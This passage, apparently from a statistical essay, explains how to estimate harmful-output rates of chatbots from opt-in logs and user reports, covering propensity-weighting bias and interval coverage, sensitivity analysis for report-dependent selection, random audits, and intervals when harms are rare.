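When the propensity model is wrong, every draw has the same bias, so the between-draw variance B doesn't include it. The within-draw variance W doesn't include it either, because each Vⱼ measures scatter around the estimate, not around the true rate. Bootstrapping the whole procedure doesn't help, since each round fits the same wrong model again.

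The between-draw variance B can reflect a modelling error only if the error affects some draws and not others. Suppose half the draws come from a model that includes conversation type and half from one that omits it. The estimates then cluster around 0.29% and 0.15%, B rises to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the pooled interval runs from 0.05% to 0.39%. This interval contains the true rate, but only because one of the two models was right. If nobody recorded conversation type, the model that includes it can't be fitted.

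A wrong model can also make the estimate look more precise. Leaving the kind of conversation out of the model removes the heavy weights on sensitive conversations. The standard error then falls from 0.066 to 0.029 percentage points, so an analyst who chose the model with the narrowest interval would choose the wrong one.

### Coverage when there is a bias

Suppose the estimate is approximately normal, with bias b and standard error s, and the analyst estimates s correctly. The estimate is then p + b + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The 95% interval contains p when the total error b + sZ lies between −1.96s and 1.96s, or equivalently when Z lies between −1.96 − b/s and 1.96 − b/s. The coverage is therefore

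Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The sign of b makes no difference.

The coverage of a 95% interval depends only on the ratio of bias to standard error. A bias of a quarter of a standard error lowers coverage by less than one percentage point. Coverage falls to 83% when the bias is one standard error, 48% at two, and 15% at three. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size while the bias stays the same, collecting four times as much data doubles the ratio.

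Most propensity models fall somewhere between a correct model and one that leaves out the kind of conversation. Suppose a topic classifier recognises half of the sensitive conversations and labels the other half as everyday. Weighting by its labels removes about half of the bias, giving an average estimate of 0.22%. The table shows the formula's results for logs of three sizes, assuming the traffic mix is known.

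| Conversations in the log | Kind recorded correctly | Half of sensitive conversations recognised | Kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850 | 95% | 93% | 66% |
| 18,500 | 95% | 72% | 0.2% |
| 185,000 | 95% | 0.8% | 0% |

The half-working classifier leaves a bias of 0.07 percentage points whether the log has 1,850 conversations or 185,000. In the smaller log, the standard error is more than twice as large as the bias, so the classifier seems almost good enough. In the larger log, the standard error is much smaller, and the intervals nearly always miss the true rate.

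The normal approximation is rough when harmful outputs are few. When the propensity model omits the kind of conversation, an exact calculation with Poisson counts gives coverage of 53% instead of 66% for the smallest log, which contains about three harmful outputs, and 0.8% instead of 0.2% for the middle one. By either calculation, coverage falls sharply as the log grows.

Widening the interval enough to restore 95% coverage would require knowing roughly how large the bias is. With 18,500 conversations and the kind left out, the interval would have to extend about 0.19 percentage points on either side of the estimate instead of 0.056, or 3.3 times as wide. Xie and Meng's conservative rule widens an interval by at most 41%, and it would not widen this one at all because B is zero.

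### A simulation with right and wrong models

Rafei and colleagues tested their synthetic-population method, and several alternatives, on an artificial population of 50,000. In the main setting, they drew a self-selected sample of 500 and a reference sample of 1,000. Each member's chance of entering the self-selected sample was a logistic function of a single covariate, x. The outcome depended on x, on the design of the reference survey and on random differences between clusters. The researchers ran four versions, with a linear, cubic, exponential or wave-shaped effect of x on the outcome. To make a model wrong, they fitted it with x² instead of x. They repeated each simulation 1,008 times and pooled the results with Rubin's rules.

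The table shows their results for a yes-or-no outcome, the closest to a harm label. The doubly robust rows show their own method, which uses the estimated inclusion probability as a predictor in the outcome model. The first three columns of figures are for the linear version.

| Method | Bias, as a share of the true rate | Estimated standard error ÷ actual | Coverage | Coverage across all four versions |
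|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44.5% | 1.01 | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting, right model | −1.4% | 1.06 | 93.6% | 93.2–93.6% |
| Weighting, wrong model | 31.4% | 1.01 | 0.3% | 0–2.4% |
| Doubly robust, both models right | 0.3% | 1.03 | 94.4% | 93.2–94.4% |
| Doubly robust, only propensity model right | 0.5% | 1.03 | 94.0% | 93.8–94.5% |
| Doubly robust, only outcome model right | 0.2% | 1.04 | 93.8% | 93.7–94.9% |
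| Doubly robust, both models wrong | 30.7% | 1.03 | 0.1% | 0–1.6% |

With the wrong propensity model, weighting removed less than a third of the bias, and the resulting interval contained the true rate in three of the 1,008 runs. The estimated standard error was within 1% of the actual one, so the intervals missed because of the remaining bias. This matches the coverage formula, in which a bias of 31.4% and a standard error of 6.6% imply coverage of 0.3%. The wrong model's intervals were also about a third narrower than the right model's.

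Larger samples made coverage worse. In the cubic version, intervals from the wrong weights covered the true rate 6.2% of the time when both samples had 500 members. Coverage fell to 2.4% when the reference sample had 1,000 members, and to 0.7% when the self-selected sample had 1,000 and the reference sample 500. The bias was close to 30% in all three cases.

Rafei and colleagues' doubly robust method recovered when either of its models was right. A more familiar doubly robust estimate, which weights the outcome model's errors, also recovered. When only the outcome model was right, this estimate had 94.5% coverage in the linear version, but its intervals were 54% wider because the wrong weights still added noise, even though they no longer caused much bias.

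Even with the right models, coverage was usually slightly below 95%. The gap was larger when a few members had very small chances of inclusion and therefore very large weights. In that setting, with 1,000 self-selected members and 500 in the reference sample, weighted intervals from the right model covered the true rate 90% to 92% of the time, even though the estimated standard errors were 5% to 8% too large. This is probably because samples that miss the rare, heavily weighted members give both a poor estimate and a standard error that is too small. The coverage formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a normal distribution.

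### Models that are only slightly wrong

Giving the propensity model only x² removes the information about whether x is high or low. Analysts who have the right covariates but choose the wrong curve usually make smaller errors, and their intervals can still perform well.

Leedy and Kim always fitted a propensity model that was linear on the logistic scale, but they drew their self-selected samples in three ways. One matched the model, one followed a quadratic curve, and one took 70% of its members from the lower half of a covariate and 30% from the upper half. Across the three designs and two types of outcome, intervals from weighting alone covered the true value 92% to 96% of the time. Coverage for their doubly robust estimate was 94% to 95%, even when both of its models were straight lines fitted to curved relations. Coverage for the unadjusted mean was 0% to 40%.

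With the quadratic selection rule and a linear outcome, the bias of the weighted mean was about half a standard error, for which the formula gives 92% coverage. Simulated coverage was slightly higher, at 93.3%, because the estimated standard errors were about 6% too large, which hid some of the loss of coverage. If both samples were ten times as large, the bias stayed the same, and the standard errors were estimated correctly, coverage would fall to about 63%.

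ncn-foreigners' *IPW (MLE) on the Kim et al. (2021) DGP* (2026) reports similar results for nonprobsvy, a software package for analysing non-probability samples. Its simulations also take 70% of the self-selected sample from one side of a dividing line and 30% from the other. For three outcomes, with standard errors calculated either from a formula or by bootstrap, the coverage of weighting alone ranged from 94.8% to 95.8%. According to ncn-foreigners' *nonprobsvy Coverage*, 500 runs leave a simulation error of about one percentage point, so none of these figures is clearly different from 95%.

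ncn-foreigners describes the propensity model as correctly specified for the linear outcomes, while Leedy and Kim classify the same kind of design as misspecified. A smooth logistic curve cannot reproduce a sudden jump in the chance of selection, so Leedy and Kim's description seems more accurate. But the disagreement has little practical effect at this sample size. For the first outcome, the bias was −0.026 and the average estimated standard error 0.110, a ratio of about one quarter. With ten times the data and the same bias, coverage would be about 88%.

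### Can flexible models and double robustness prevent failure?

These results support a reasonable defence of weighting. Analysts rarely replace a covariate with its square, and a tree-based model given x can learn the shape of its effect without the analyst specifying it. If the propensity model is still somewhat wrong, an outcome model can remove much of the remaining bias. On this view, the near-zero coverage in Rafei and colleagues' simulations comes from an artificial mistake and is little guide to how intervals perform in careful analyses.

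The defence is convincing when the data include the covariates that matter and the analyst only has to find the right curve, but much weaker when a covariate is missing. Rafei and colleagues also tested flexible methods, which used a Gaussian process or a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) to relate the outcome to the estimated inclusion probability. With both models wrong and moderate weights, these methods had 0% to 3% coverage for the yes-or-no outcome, no better than the simpler ones. The smooth curve could take any shape, but the inclusion probability it used was based only on x², so the curve could not recover information that x² lacks.

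Double robustness has the same limit, because the two models usually use the same covariates. If nobody recorded whether a user was in distress, neither the model of sharing nor the model of harm can include it.

Chat logs are a hard case because they record little about users and can be very large. For an equally weighted rate of 0.15% in a log the size of WildChat-4.8M, the standard error would be about 0.002 percentage points if conversations were independent. A bias of 0.005 points, only one-thirtieth of the rate, would reduce coverage to about 20%. An estimate that close would be excellent for most purposes, but the interval would still be dishonest because it would be much narrower than the method's accuracy justifies.

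So complete failure is unlikely for a modest sample with rich covariates, such as the cultural survey that Leedy and Kim analysed. For a large log with only topic, language and length as covariates, coverage could realistically be near zero even if the estimate is much better than the raw rate.

### What balance checks can detect

Analysts often test their weights with a balance check, which requires no harm labels. It compares the weighted log with the reference sample one covariate at a time. If 10% of the traffic is sensitive, about 10% of the weighted log should be sensitive too.

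Comparing the log with the reference sample works well for covariates that someone recorded but the model left out or handled badly. In the running example, sensitive conversations make up 2.7% of the unweighted log and about 10% of the reference sample. With 2,000 reference conversations, the standard error of the 10% figure is 0.67 percentage points, so the gap would be obvious. Comparing the average of x would probably also have exposed the wrong model in Rafei and colleagues' simulations.

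Some weights pass the check by construction. For example, Leedy and Kim's doubly robust method forces the covariate totals to agree, so a match on those totals is not evidence that the model is right. A more useful check compares covariates that the model did not use, along with squares and combinations of those it did, such as long conversations about health.

Covariate differences that remain after weighting can pass the usual balance check and still reduce the interval's coverage. A common rule of thumb accepts differences below a tenth of a standard deviation, which is three percentage points for a kind of conversation that makes up 10% of traffic. If sensitive conversations made up 7% of the weighted log instead of 10%, the estimated harmful-output rate would be about 0.06 percentage points too low. The interval's coverage would then be about 79% with 18,500 conversations and 4% with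 185,000. The acceptable difference should therefore shrink as the log grows, and it should be smallest for covariates that strongly predict harm.

The balance check can fail to detect errors in the covariates. The classifier that recognises only half of the sensitive conversations labels 5% of the traffic and 5% of the weighted log as sensitive, so the balance looks perfect. But 10% of the traffic is actually sensitive, compared with only 6.3% of the weighted log, because the unrecognised sensitive conversations have the same low weight as everyday ones.

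Rafei and colleagues analysed crash-injury data that suggest better balance does not guarantee a better estimate. They weighted 1,738 people from trauma centres that tended to recruit the severely injured, using a national crash survey of 7,721 people as the reference sample. The weights removed or reduced many of the differences in eight covariates, including age, seatbelt use and crash severity. The survey also recorded injuries, which provided a benchmark. Estimates from propensity weighting alone were still biased, and those for head and chest injuries were further from the benchmark than the unweighted estimates. The example is only suggestive, because the researchers compared two sets of weights, with a correlation of 0.69, and showed the balance for only one.

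Balance on recorded covariates provides no direct evidence about unrecorded ones. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* suggests an indirect test. The analyst chooses a variable that resembles the outcome and is available in both samples, then fits a model in each sample that predicts this variable from the covariates. If the covariates capture everything important about selection, the two fitted models should be similar. A large difference means either that the chosen variable should be added to the covariates or that selection may not be ignorable.

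In chat data, refusals could stand in for harm, and a company could record them in the reference sample without releasing any text. Suppose the system refuses 1% of everyday requests and 10% of sensitive ones, and nobody recorded which conversations are sensitive. Refusals would then appear in 1.9% of the traffic but only about 1.2% of the log. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference a little more than half the time with 2,000 reference conversations, and about 98% of the time with 10,000. The test therefore needs a larger reference sample than the weighting does.

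A matching refusal rate would be evidence against unrecorded differences that affect both refusals and harm, but much weaker evidence against differences that affect harm alone. For example, if users withhold conversations because the answers hurt them, the log could contain too few harmful outputs even when the refusal rate and every recorded covariate match closely.

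## Reports that depend on the harm itself

People usually report a chatbot's answer because something in it upset them, so selection depends on the harm itself, and weighting by covariates cannot correct the resulting bias. Even ordinary opt-in surveys seem to have a good deal of bias that covariates don't remove. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* quotes a finding by Mercer, Lau and Kennedy that their best adjustment, with rich covariates, removed only about 30% of the original bias. To estimate a harmful-output rate from reports, the analyst has to know how strongly reporting depends on harm.

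### From the share of reports to the rate

Let r₁ be the probability that a user reports a harmful output, r₀ the probability that a user reports a harmless one, and k = r₁/r₀. Out of N interactions, users report about Npr₁ harmful outputs and N(1 − p)r₀ harmless ones. The harmful share among the reports is therefore

s = pr₁ / [pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀] = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = s / [s + k(1 − s)].

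Suppose graders find that 40% of reports concern outputs that are harmful under the stated definition, while the rest complain about refusals, mistakes or tone. If users were equally likely to report harmful and harmless outputs, the harmful-output rate would be 40%. If they were k = 100 times as likely to report a harmful output as a harmless one, the rate would be 0.66%, and with k = 1,000 it would be 0.07%. When harm is rare, the rate is almost inversely proportional to k, so a tenfold error in k causes a nearly tenfold error in the rate.

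If each report's topic or language is known, it is better to apply the formula separately to each kind of conversation and average the results, weighted by traffic share. Otherwise k also reflects differences in how readily each group of users complains. The value of k need not be large, and it may even be below 1 for harms that users tend to enjoy, such as the distortions that Sharma and colleagues studied.

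### Why the reports cannot reveal k

Suppose users of the service in the running example report 500 of its million conversations, 200 with harmful outputs and 300 without. The analyst has only these two counts from which to estimate three unknowns, p, r₁ and r₀. Every row of this table predicts exactly those counts.

| k | Harmful-output rate | Harmful outputs in the month | Share of them that users report |
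|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 400,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 6.25% | 62,500 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.66% | 6,620 | 3% |
| 229 | 0.29% | 2,900 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 670 | 30% |
| 3,333 | 0.02% | 200 | 100% |

The fourth row is the true one, but nothing in the reports shows that. More reports would make the estimate of s more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of k. Reading the reports more closely wouldn't help either, because the missing information is about harmful outputs that nobody reported.

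### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of any self-selected mean as a product of three factors. For a harmful share s in a collection of n interactions out of N, with f = n/N, the identity is

s − p = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across all N interactions, between entering the collection and being harmful. The second factor measures data quantity and is zero when the collection contains every interaction. The third, σ = √(p(1 − p)), measures how much the outcome varies, and Meng calls it the difficulty of the problem. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any collection whose recorded labels are correct.

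| | Opt-in log | User reports |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations collected | 18,500 | 500 |
| Quality, ρ | −0.0035 | 0.165 |
| Quantity, √((1 − f)/f) | 7.3 | 44.7 |
| Difficulty, σ | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Error, in percentage points | −0.14 | +39.7 |

A correlation as small as −0.0035 is enough to halve the estimated rate in the log. A self-selected sample has the same mean squared error as a random sample of about f/[(1 − f)ρ²] conversations. That is about 1,500 conversations for the log, which contains 18,500, and less than one for the reports. The harmful share among reports is therefore a worse estimate of the rate than the label of a single conversation drawn at random.

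The error also equals ρ√(N − 1) times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. This multiple is 3.5 in the log and would be 35 for a service with 100 million conversations and the same ρ. Meng applied this formula to polls before the 2016 American presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

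Weighting changes two of the factors. ρ becomes the correlation between harm and an interaction's weight, where interactions outside the collection have a weight of zero. The quantity factor becomes √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights inside the collection divided by their mean. Uneven weights therefore increase the error unless they also reduce the correlation.

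The analyst cannot determine ρ from the collection alone, because it contains only selected interactions. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about online health surveys. If another source gives the true population value, the analyst can solve the identity for ρ. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) did this for several surveys, using government vaccination records for the true values.

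### A test on simulated feedback

Chatbot companies collect many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and dissatisfied users are more likely to leave one. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested whether a Bayesian model could recover the true share of satisfactory answers from such ratings. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. They took 5,000 prompts with 20,000 answers and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true share 62.5%. Then they hid the scores and simulated which answers users would rate.

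The simulator sorted prompts into 18 topics. In each topic, users rated a satisfactory answer with a probability between 2% and 12%, and an unsatisfactory one k times as often. Each topic had its own k, drawn between 1 and a maximum that the researchers varied. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Maximum k | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Models with weak priors | Model told the approximate response rates |
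|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1–11 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 13–27 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 25 | 22–33 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43 | 31 | 16–36 | 12.9 |

According to the abstract, the raw average is off by 25 to 43 points across these settings, but the smallest error in the results is 2.5 points. The abstract's figure of 22 to 33 points for weak priors applies only when the maximum k is 10. The informed model's errors do range from 4 to 13 points. That model assumed, with wide margins on both figures, that users rate about 7% of satisfactory answers and rate unsatisfactory ones about 2.5 times as often. It had no strong prior on quality itself.

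Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates and a maximum k of 10. The informed model's 95% intervals contained the true share in all 50 trials, but they were typically 40 points wide, and their centres were too low in 45 trials. The simplest weak-prior model, which assumes ignorable selection within each topic, gave intervals about 6 points wide that never contained the true share.

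Knowing the approximate response rates clearly helped. But the simulator's average response rate for satisfactory answers was also 7%, and its median k at this setting was 3.2, close to the supplied 2.5. Bayesian intervals should have about the right coverage when the true values come from a distribution much like the prior. The 50 successes therefore show that the model works when its prior is nearly right. The informed model's errors were largest at maximum values of 1 and 30, where the supplied ratio was furthest from the simulated ones. When responding did not depend on satisfaction, the model did much worse than plain weighting.

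Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can set these priors from a dashboard without knowing the system's quality. But a dashboard shows only the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, which equals k times the ratio of unsatisfactory to satisfactory answers. To get k, they suggest assuming that half of all answers are satisfactory. If the dashboard shows twice as many thumbs down as thumbs up, this gives k = 2, and putting that value back into the formula just returns the assumed one half. They argue that the wide margins cover the error, which is plausible when between 30% and 70% of answers are satisfactory. The argument fails for rare harms. If 40% of reports are harmful and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the implied k ranges from about 6,700 down to 66, so setting a prior on k from the reports alone amounts to guessing the rate.

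The informed model and the simplest one also predicted the observed ratings about equally well, although the informed model's error was 8 points and the simplest model's was 26. Fit to the observed ratings would therefore have given an analyst almost no basis for choosing between them.

Real feedback is messier than the simulated feedback. The simulated users never clicked the wrong button or complained about something else, and they rated 17% of answers, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for deployed systems. The analysis also dropped 49% of the interactions because their prompts fitted no topic. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* warns that in simulations generally, investigators test the departures from a model that they thought of, and real surveys can depart from it in other ways.

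### What would identify a model of reporting

Some researchers try to estimate the dependence on the outcome from the data. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, add the outcome y to the logistic propensity model:

π = 1 / [1 + exp(α + β·x + γy)].

Selection is ignorable if γ = 0. When few people take part, k is approximately e^(−γ). Estimating γ generally requires an instrument, here a covariate that predicts the outcome but has no effect on participation once the outcome and the other covariates are fixed. Participation then varies with the instrument only because the outcome does, so γ can be estimated from the size of that variation. Without an instrument, several values of γ may fit equally well, as *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) explains. Assuming a strict formula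 for both the outcome and participation can sometimes determine γ, but the estimate then depends on the formula.

In simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, methods that assumed ignorable selection were off by 19% to 38% of the true value. When people with the outcome were more likely to take part, the error of these methods was roughly twice that of the raw mean. The new estimates had biases of about 2% or less. Their 95% intervals covered the true value 90% to 92% of the time with 500 participants and 93% to 95% of the time with 2,000. However, the new estimates were less precise, with intervals 30 to 48 points wide for 500 participants. The doubly robust form also loses its protection, because the population's outcome model now depends on the participation model.

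Liu and colleagues then estimated how many people in Spain were in a good mood during the pandemic, using 584 people who had answered online advertisements. They chose self-rated health as the instrument, which assumes that health affects mood but not the decision to answer. Their estimate of γ corresponds to a k of 1.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 7. The raw share in a good mood was 44%, and the corrected share was about 30%, with a standard error of 14 points. Even with a plausible instrument, they could not tell from these data whether cheerful people were more likely to respond.

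This approach is much harder when harms are rare. Suppose a company assigns users at random to two versions of its chatbot, with harmful-output rates of 0.2% and 0.38%, and users' reporting habits are the same for both. From the harmful reports, the company can estimate that the second version's rate is 1.9 times the first's, but not how high either rate is. To estimate the rates themselves, it also needs the harmless reports. The second version should receive 0.18% fewer of these, because slightly fewer of its outputs are harmless. For that difference to reach two standard errors, the company would need about 2.5 million harmless reports on each version.

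An instrument can instead affect participation without affecting the outcome. *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) uses an HIV survey in Botswana that assigned interviewers at random. Some interviewers may persuade more people to take the test, but they cannot change anyone's HIV status. The chatbot equivalent is to show a request for feedback to randomly chosen users. In Botswana, 81% of participants had complete test results, so only 19% did not. If a request doubles the reporting rate for both harmful and harmless outputs, from 0.05% to 0.1% of conversations overall, s stays the same and the experiment provides no information about k. A request becomes informative when nearly everyone who sees it answers.

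### Sensitivity analysis

When the data cannot identify k, the analyst can show how the result changes across plausible values. *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) recommends this when a variable may cause its own missingness, as harm does in user reports. With multiple imputation, the analyst usually shifts the imputed values by δ and repeats the analysis for a range of δ, as *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) does with health records. For harm labels, the shift applies to the log-odds of harm and equals −log k when reports are rare. Setting δ = 0 gives the ignorable case.

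Often the clearest approach is to calculate the value of k at which a conclusion would change. If 40% of reported outputs are harmful, the overall rate is below 0.1% only if k exceeds 666. Readers can then judge whether users are that much more likely to report harmful outputs than harmless ones.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels. In terms of odds, the formula is

p/(1 − p) = (1/k) × s/(1 − s),

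so k cancels when the analyst compares two periods with the same k. If the harmful share of reports falls from 40% to 25%, the odds of harm have halved, whether k is 10 or 1,000. The comparison fails if reporting habits change, for instance after news coverage of a particular fault.

Opt-in logs need a sensitivity analysis too, although their k is probably much closer to 1 because users consent before they chat. Suppose that within each kind of conversation, people are between half and twice as likely to share harmful conversations as harmless ones. The weighted estimate in the running example then ranges from 0.57% down to 0.15%. This range is wider than the sampling interval of 0.16% to 0.42%, and both of its ends also have sampling error.

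A related method uses the covariates to bound the possible bias. Martinez, West and Andridge (2026), in *The Survey Statistician*, review measures that combine the covariates into a single prediction X of the outcome. The analyst assumes that selection depends on (1 − φ)X + φY, where Y is the outcome or, for a yes-or-no outcome, a continuous score underlying it. The data cannot determine φ, so the analyst reports the estimated bias from φ = 0, where selection is ignorable, to φ = 1, where it depends on the outcome alone. For a continuous outcome, the bias at φ = 1 is 1/c² times the bias at φ = 0, where c is the correlation between X and Y in the sample. If c = 0.4, it is about six times as large.

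The method performed well when researchers treated smartphone owners in a large American survey as a self-selected sample, as long as the correlation was above about 0.3. But the correlation in the running example's log would be roughly 0.17 with only the kind of conversation as a covariate. The method also infers the bias from the difference in X between the sample and the population, so if the covariates match perfectly, it estimates no bias for any φ, even if users report harmful outputs far more often than harmless ones.

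### Bounds

The harmful-output rate can be bounded without a model of reporting by allowing the unobserved interactions to have any distribution. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025) takes this approach for pupils who miss international school tests. With 200 harmful and 300 harmless reports from a million conversations, the harmful-output rate must lie between 0.02% and 99.97%. If users are at least as likely to report harmful outputs as harmless ones, the upper bound falls to 40%.

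Assumptions about r₁ narrow the range further. If users report at least 1% of harmful outputs, there are at most 20,000 of them, and the rate is at most 2%. If users report at most half, there are at least 400, and the rate is at least 0.04%. This range is wide, but its two assumptions are explicit, so a reader can easily dispute them. Calculating it also requires the total number of conversations, which outsiders rarely have.

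### A small random audit

A company can estimate k by grading a random sample of its own traffic. Suppose it audits 10,000 conversations from the running example and finds 29 harmful outputs. The odds of harm are 0.0029 in the audit and 0.67 among the reports, so k is about 229. The 95% interval for k, which allows for chance in both samples, is roughly 150 to 340.

The audit has already estimated the rate directly, so k is useful mainly afterwards. Suppose the company again receives 500 reports next month, of which 25% are harmful. Using k = 229 gives a rate of 0.15%, with an interval of about 0.09% to 0.23%. A new audit of 10,000 conversations would be slightly less precise, since it would find only about 15 harmful outputs. If the company published k, outsiders could also turn their own collections of reports into rates, as long as those reports came through the same channel.

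All of this assumes that k stays the same. If publicity makes users twice as likely to report harmful outputs and no more likely to report harmless ones, the old k will make the estimated rate about twice as high as it should be. The company must therefore repeat the audit periodically, and certainly after changing the reporting form. It must also choose the audited conversations at random. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking their model against a small set of labelled interactions, but a set that staff picked for convenience would have its own selection problem.

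### Carrying a prior on k through Rubin's rules

An analyst who knows k only roughly can draw a new value of k for each completed dataset. The between variance B then includes the uncertainty about k, and so does the interval. *Addressing missing data mechanism uncertainty using multiple-model multiple imputation* (2013) did this for a clinical trial. It imputed the missing outcomes several times under each of many assumptions about why they were missing, then pooled the results with a nested version of the combining rules.

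For user reports, the calculation is simplest on the log-odds scale, where the interval cannot go below zero. With h harmful reports out of n, draw j gives

log[p̂ⱼ/(1 − p̂ⱼ)] = log[h/(n − h)] − log kⱼ.

The within variance is W = 1/h + 1/(n − h), and B is the variance of log kⱼ across draws. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that k is between 50 and 1,000, and represents this with a normal distribution for log k. For 200 harmful reports out of 500, W is 0.008 and B is about 0.58. With several hundred draws, Rubin's rules give an estimate of 0.30% and an interval from 0.07% to 1.3%. If the analyst had fixed k at about 224, the middle of its range on the log scale, the interval would have been 0.25% to 0.36%.

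Nearly 99% of the variance comes from the prior, so ten times as many reports would leave the interval almost unchanged. The prior's dominance also makes coverage depend on the service's true k for the month. In repeated studies of the same service, nearly every interval will contain the true rate if k is 229, but almost none will if k is 2,000. The stated 95% is the average coverage over services whose values of k are distributed like the prior, which is what Morandi and Viswanathan measured in their simulation.

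The prior must therefore be based on evidence from outside the reports. Meng suggests using the known errors of past surveys as a prior for the next one, and repeated audits could similarly provide a distribution for k. Without such evidence, the analyst can only widen the prior. A range for k of 10 to 10,000 gives an interval from 0.007% to 6.3%. The lower end is impossible, because with 200 harmful reports in a million conversations, the rate must be at least 0.02%.

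## Rare harms and graders that make mistakes

The coverage formula is unreliable when there are few harmful outputs, even if the propensity model is correct. For the smallest log in the earlier table, which has 1,850 conversations with their kind recorded correctly, the formula gave 95% coverage, but an exact calculation gives 73%. Both calculations assume that every harm label is correct, which is seldom true when another AI model does the grading.

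### Few harmful outputs

The small log has 1,800 everyday conversations, each standing for 500 in the traffic, and 50 sensitive ones, each standing for 2,000. One harmful everyday output adds 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, and one harmful sensitive output adds 0.2. On average, the log contains 1.8 harmful everyday outputs and one harmful sensitive output, so the average estimate equals the true rate of 0.29%. But 36% of such logs contain no harmful sensitive output, and their estimates average 0.09%. A few contain three or more and give estimates of at least 0.6%, so the distribution of estimates is skewed, with a long upper tail.

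The analyst calculates the standard error from the same few outputs, so a low estimate usually comes with a narrow interval. A log with two harmful everyday outputs and no harmful sensitive ones gives an estimate of 0.10% and an upper limit of 0.24%. In nearly all the misses, as in this one, the whole interval is below the true rate. A more typical log, with two harmful everyday outputs and one harmful sensitive one, gives an estimate of 0.30% and an interval from −0.11% to 0.71%, whose lower limit is impossible. In the full log of 18,500 conversations, with about 28 harmful outputs, coverage is about 93%.

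### No harmful outputs

About 6% of the small logs contain no harmful output. In these logs, the estimate and its variance are zero in every completed dataset, whatever the weights, so W and B are both zero and Rubin's rules return an interval from zero to zero. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling a log without harmful outputs cannot produce one. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that bootstrap and Student's t intervals can both collapse in this way.

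It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be. If it were U, then n independent outputs would all be harmless with probability (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

known as the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact version to show that an audit needs 2,995 clean cases to put a rate below 0.1%. The limit fails if the cases are dependent, or if the auditor decides when to stop by looking at the results. For a two-sided 95% interval, 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the limit is about 3.7/n.

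Unequal weights make the rule too optimistic. With n = 1,850 the upper limit is 0.16%, and with Kish's effective sample size of about 1,540 it is 0.19%. But all the harm could be in the sensitive conversations, which make up 10% of traffic but only 50 of the conversations in the log. Up to 5.8% of sensitive outputs could be harmful, which is 0.58% of all traffic. Suppose 4% of sensitive outputs and no everyday outputs were harmful, for an overall rate of 0.4%. About 13% of logs this size would then contain no harmful output, and in all of those the 0.19% limit would be below the true rate.

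### Intervals that cannot go below zero

One remedy is to pool on the logit scale. The analyst converts each estimate to log[p̂ⱼ/(1 − p̂ⱼ)], divides its standard error by p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ), applies Rubin's rules and converts the limits back to probabilities. The interval then stays between 0 and 1 and extends further above the estimate than below it. The method still requires at least one harmful output, because the logit of zero is undefined.

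Another method starts from the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, which contains every rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For a weighted log, the analyst replaces the sample size with an effective one, p̂(1 − p̂)/V, and the count with p̂ times that size. The typical small log has an effective size of about 680 and an effective count of two.

| Method | Interval for the typical small log | Coverage over repeated small logs |
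|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.11% to 0.71% | 73% |
| Exact-type with effective sample size | 0.04% to 1.07% | 82% |
| Logit scale | 0.08% to 1.18% | 90% |

The exact-type interval does worse than its name suggests because its effective sample size also depends on the few harmful outputs. For example, it treats a log with one harmful everyday output and no sensitive ones as a random sample of 2,000. The table counts every log without harmful outputs as a miss. Using the 0.58% limit for those logs would raise each interval's coverage by six percentage points, to 96% for the logit scale.

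The logit scale can do much worse when samples without events are common. *Multiple Imputation for Small, Extremely High Efficacy Clinical Trials with Binary Endpoints* (Tan, Xu and Wang, 2025) simulated trials of 10 to 50 patients with success rates up to 99%, equivalent to failure rates as low as 1%. Across 64 settings, the lowest coverage of a 95% interval was 35% for logit pooling, 47% for the normal version of Rubin's rules, 95% for a modified Clopper–Pearson method and 92% for a fully Bayesian method. The Bayesian intervals were on average 12 points narrower than the Clopper–Pearson ones. The data were unweighted and missing completely at random, so coverage may be worse for weighted logs.

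For a chat log, the Bayesian method repeatedly draws a plausible harm rate for each kind of conversation, combines the rates by traffic share, and takes percentiles of the results. A common prior has the same effect as adding half a harmful output to each kind. This matters little with two kinds, but with fifty it would add the equivalent of 25 harmful outputs.

### The same prompt can give different outputs

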